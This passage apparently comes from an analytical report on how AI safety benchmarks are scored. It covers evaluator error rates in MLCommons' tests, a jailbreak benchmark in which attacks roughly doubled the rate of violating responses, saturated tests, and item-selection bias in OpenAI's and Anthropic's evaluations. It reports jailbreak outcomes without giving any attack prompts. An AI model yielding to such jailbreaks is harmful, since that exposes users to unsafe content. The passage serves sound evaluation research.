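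The evaluator's errors also affect the grades. MLCommons tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the grades are largely protected because the reference score has the same bias. But false alarms add to both scores, so they do not cancel out when one score is divided by the other. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5% would score 2.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score 3.9%. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.64, and the system would be graded Good instead of Very Good. Even a system with no violations would score 2% and exceed the limit for Excellent.

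For the draft jailbreak benchmark, Goel and colleagues replaced the evaluator because the old one was suited to tests in which most responses are safe, and it could not process some of the longer attacks. They ran the plain prompts again with the new evaluator so that each system's results with and without jailbreaks would be comparable. The cut-offs on the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply a reference rate of about 15.4%, so a system could give violating responses to a fifth of the prompts and still be graded Good.

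On average, jailbreaks raised the rate of violating responses from 20.1% to 39.9%. Some of that increase may have come from the evaluator. In a check on responses to jailbreak prompts, it missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses. If those error rates held for all 39 systems, the true rate under attack would be:

(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19

The same correction cannot apply to the plain prompts, because false alarms alone would then exceed the 20.1% of responses that the evaluator flagged. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on those prompts. Using one evaluator throughout therefore did not guarantee one standard, and measuring how much the jailbreaks reduced safety would require checking the evaluator's errors on responses to both plain and jailbreak prompts.

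### Replacing saturated tests

Testers can be slow to replace a test that nearly every system passes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which by 2023 could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT but remained in wide use in safety research after 2024.

OpenAI introduced its harder Production Benchmarks with ChatGPT agent because recent models performed almost perfectly on the standard test. For a time it published results from both tests, as in the documentation for GPT-5. Models evaluated on both provide only a weak link between them, because they failed the standard test so rarely.

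The way OpenAI chose the new items creates another problem. According to its documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, it built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A test built from one model's failures tends to exaggerate how much later models have improved. Suppose a developer gives an old model 1,000 conversations, and the model has a 2% chance of failing each of 900 and a 40% chance of failing each of the other 100. It fails about 58, and the developer keeps only those. If the same model were given those 58 again, it would fail only about 28% of them, because some of the original failures were bad luck.

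A new model that is equally safe overall but has unrelated weaknesses would fail only about 6% of the 58 and appear nearly five times as safe as the old one. OpenAI's real selection was presumably less mechanical, and related models probably share weaknesses, so the true bias may be much smaller. Testers could reduce this bias by using models they do not plan to compare to choose the items, or by including a random sample of other conversations.

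Anthropic expanded its old test before trying to replace it. For Opus 4.6, it added prompts about high-yield explosives and ran every prompt in Hindi as well as the six existing languages. It also tested the older models on the expanded set and warned that their figures would differ from those in earlier system cards. Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses to about 0.39% of harmful requests when averaged over the original six languages, and 0.36% when Hindi was included. Adding Hindi lowered its failure rate by about 6% in relative terms but barely changed the rate for Sonnet 4.5.

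The overall failure rate also obscured a larger gap between the two Opus models in English. Across all languages, the rates were 0.36% for Opus 4.6 and 0.31% for Opus 4.5, while in English alone they were 0.89% and 0.52%. Anthropic gave no margins of error for single languages, so the English gap may be partly chance, but a customer who works only in English would want to know about it.

Anthropic also experimented with a harder set, in which it made harmful requests less explicit and gave harmless ones elaborate justifications. It created several versions of each prompt, so the results for those versions are not independent. It kept the old test because a nearly saturated test can still reveal a clear decline. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 was 0.05 percentage points, so a rise in the failure rate from 0.36% to 0.6% would have been easy to see. A developer can use the old test to watch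 for a decline and the harder one to measure progress, as long as it reports the two separately.
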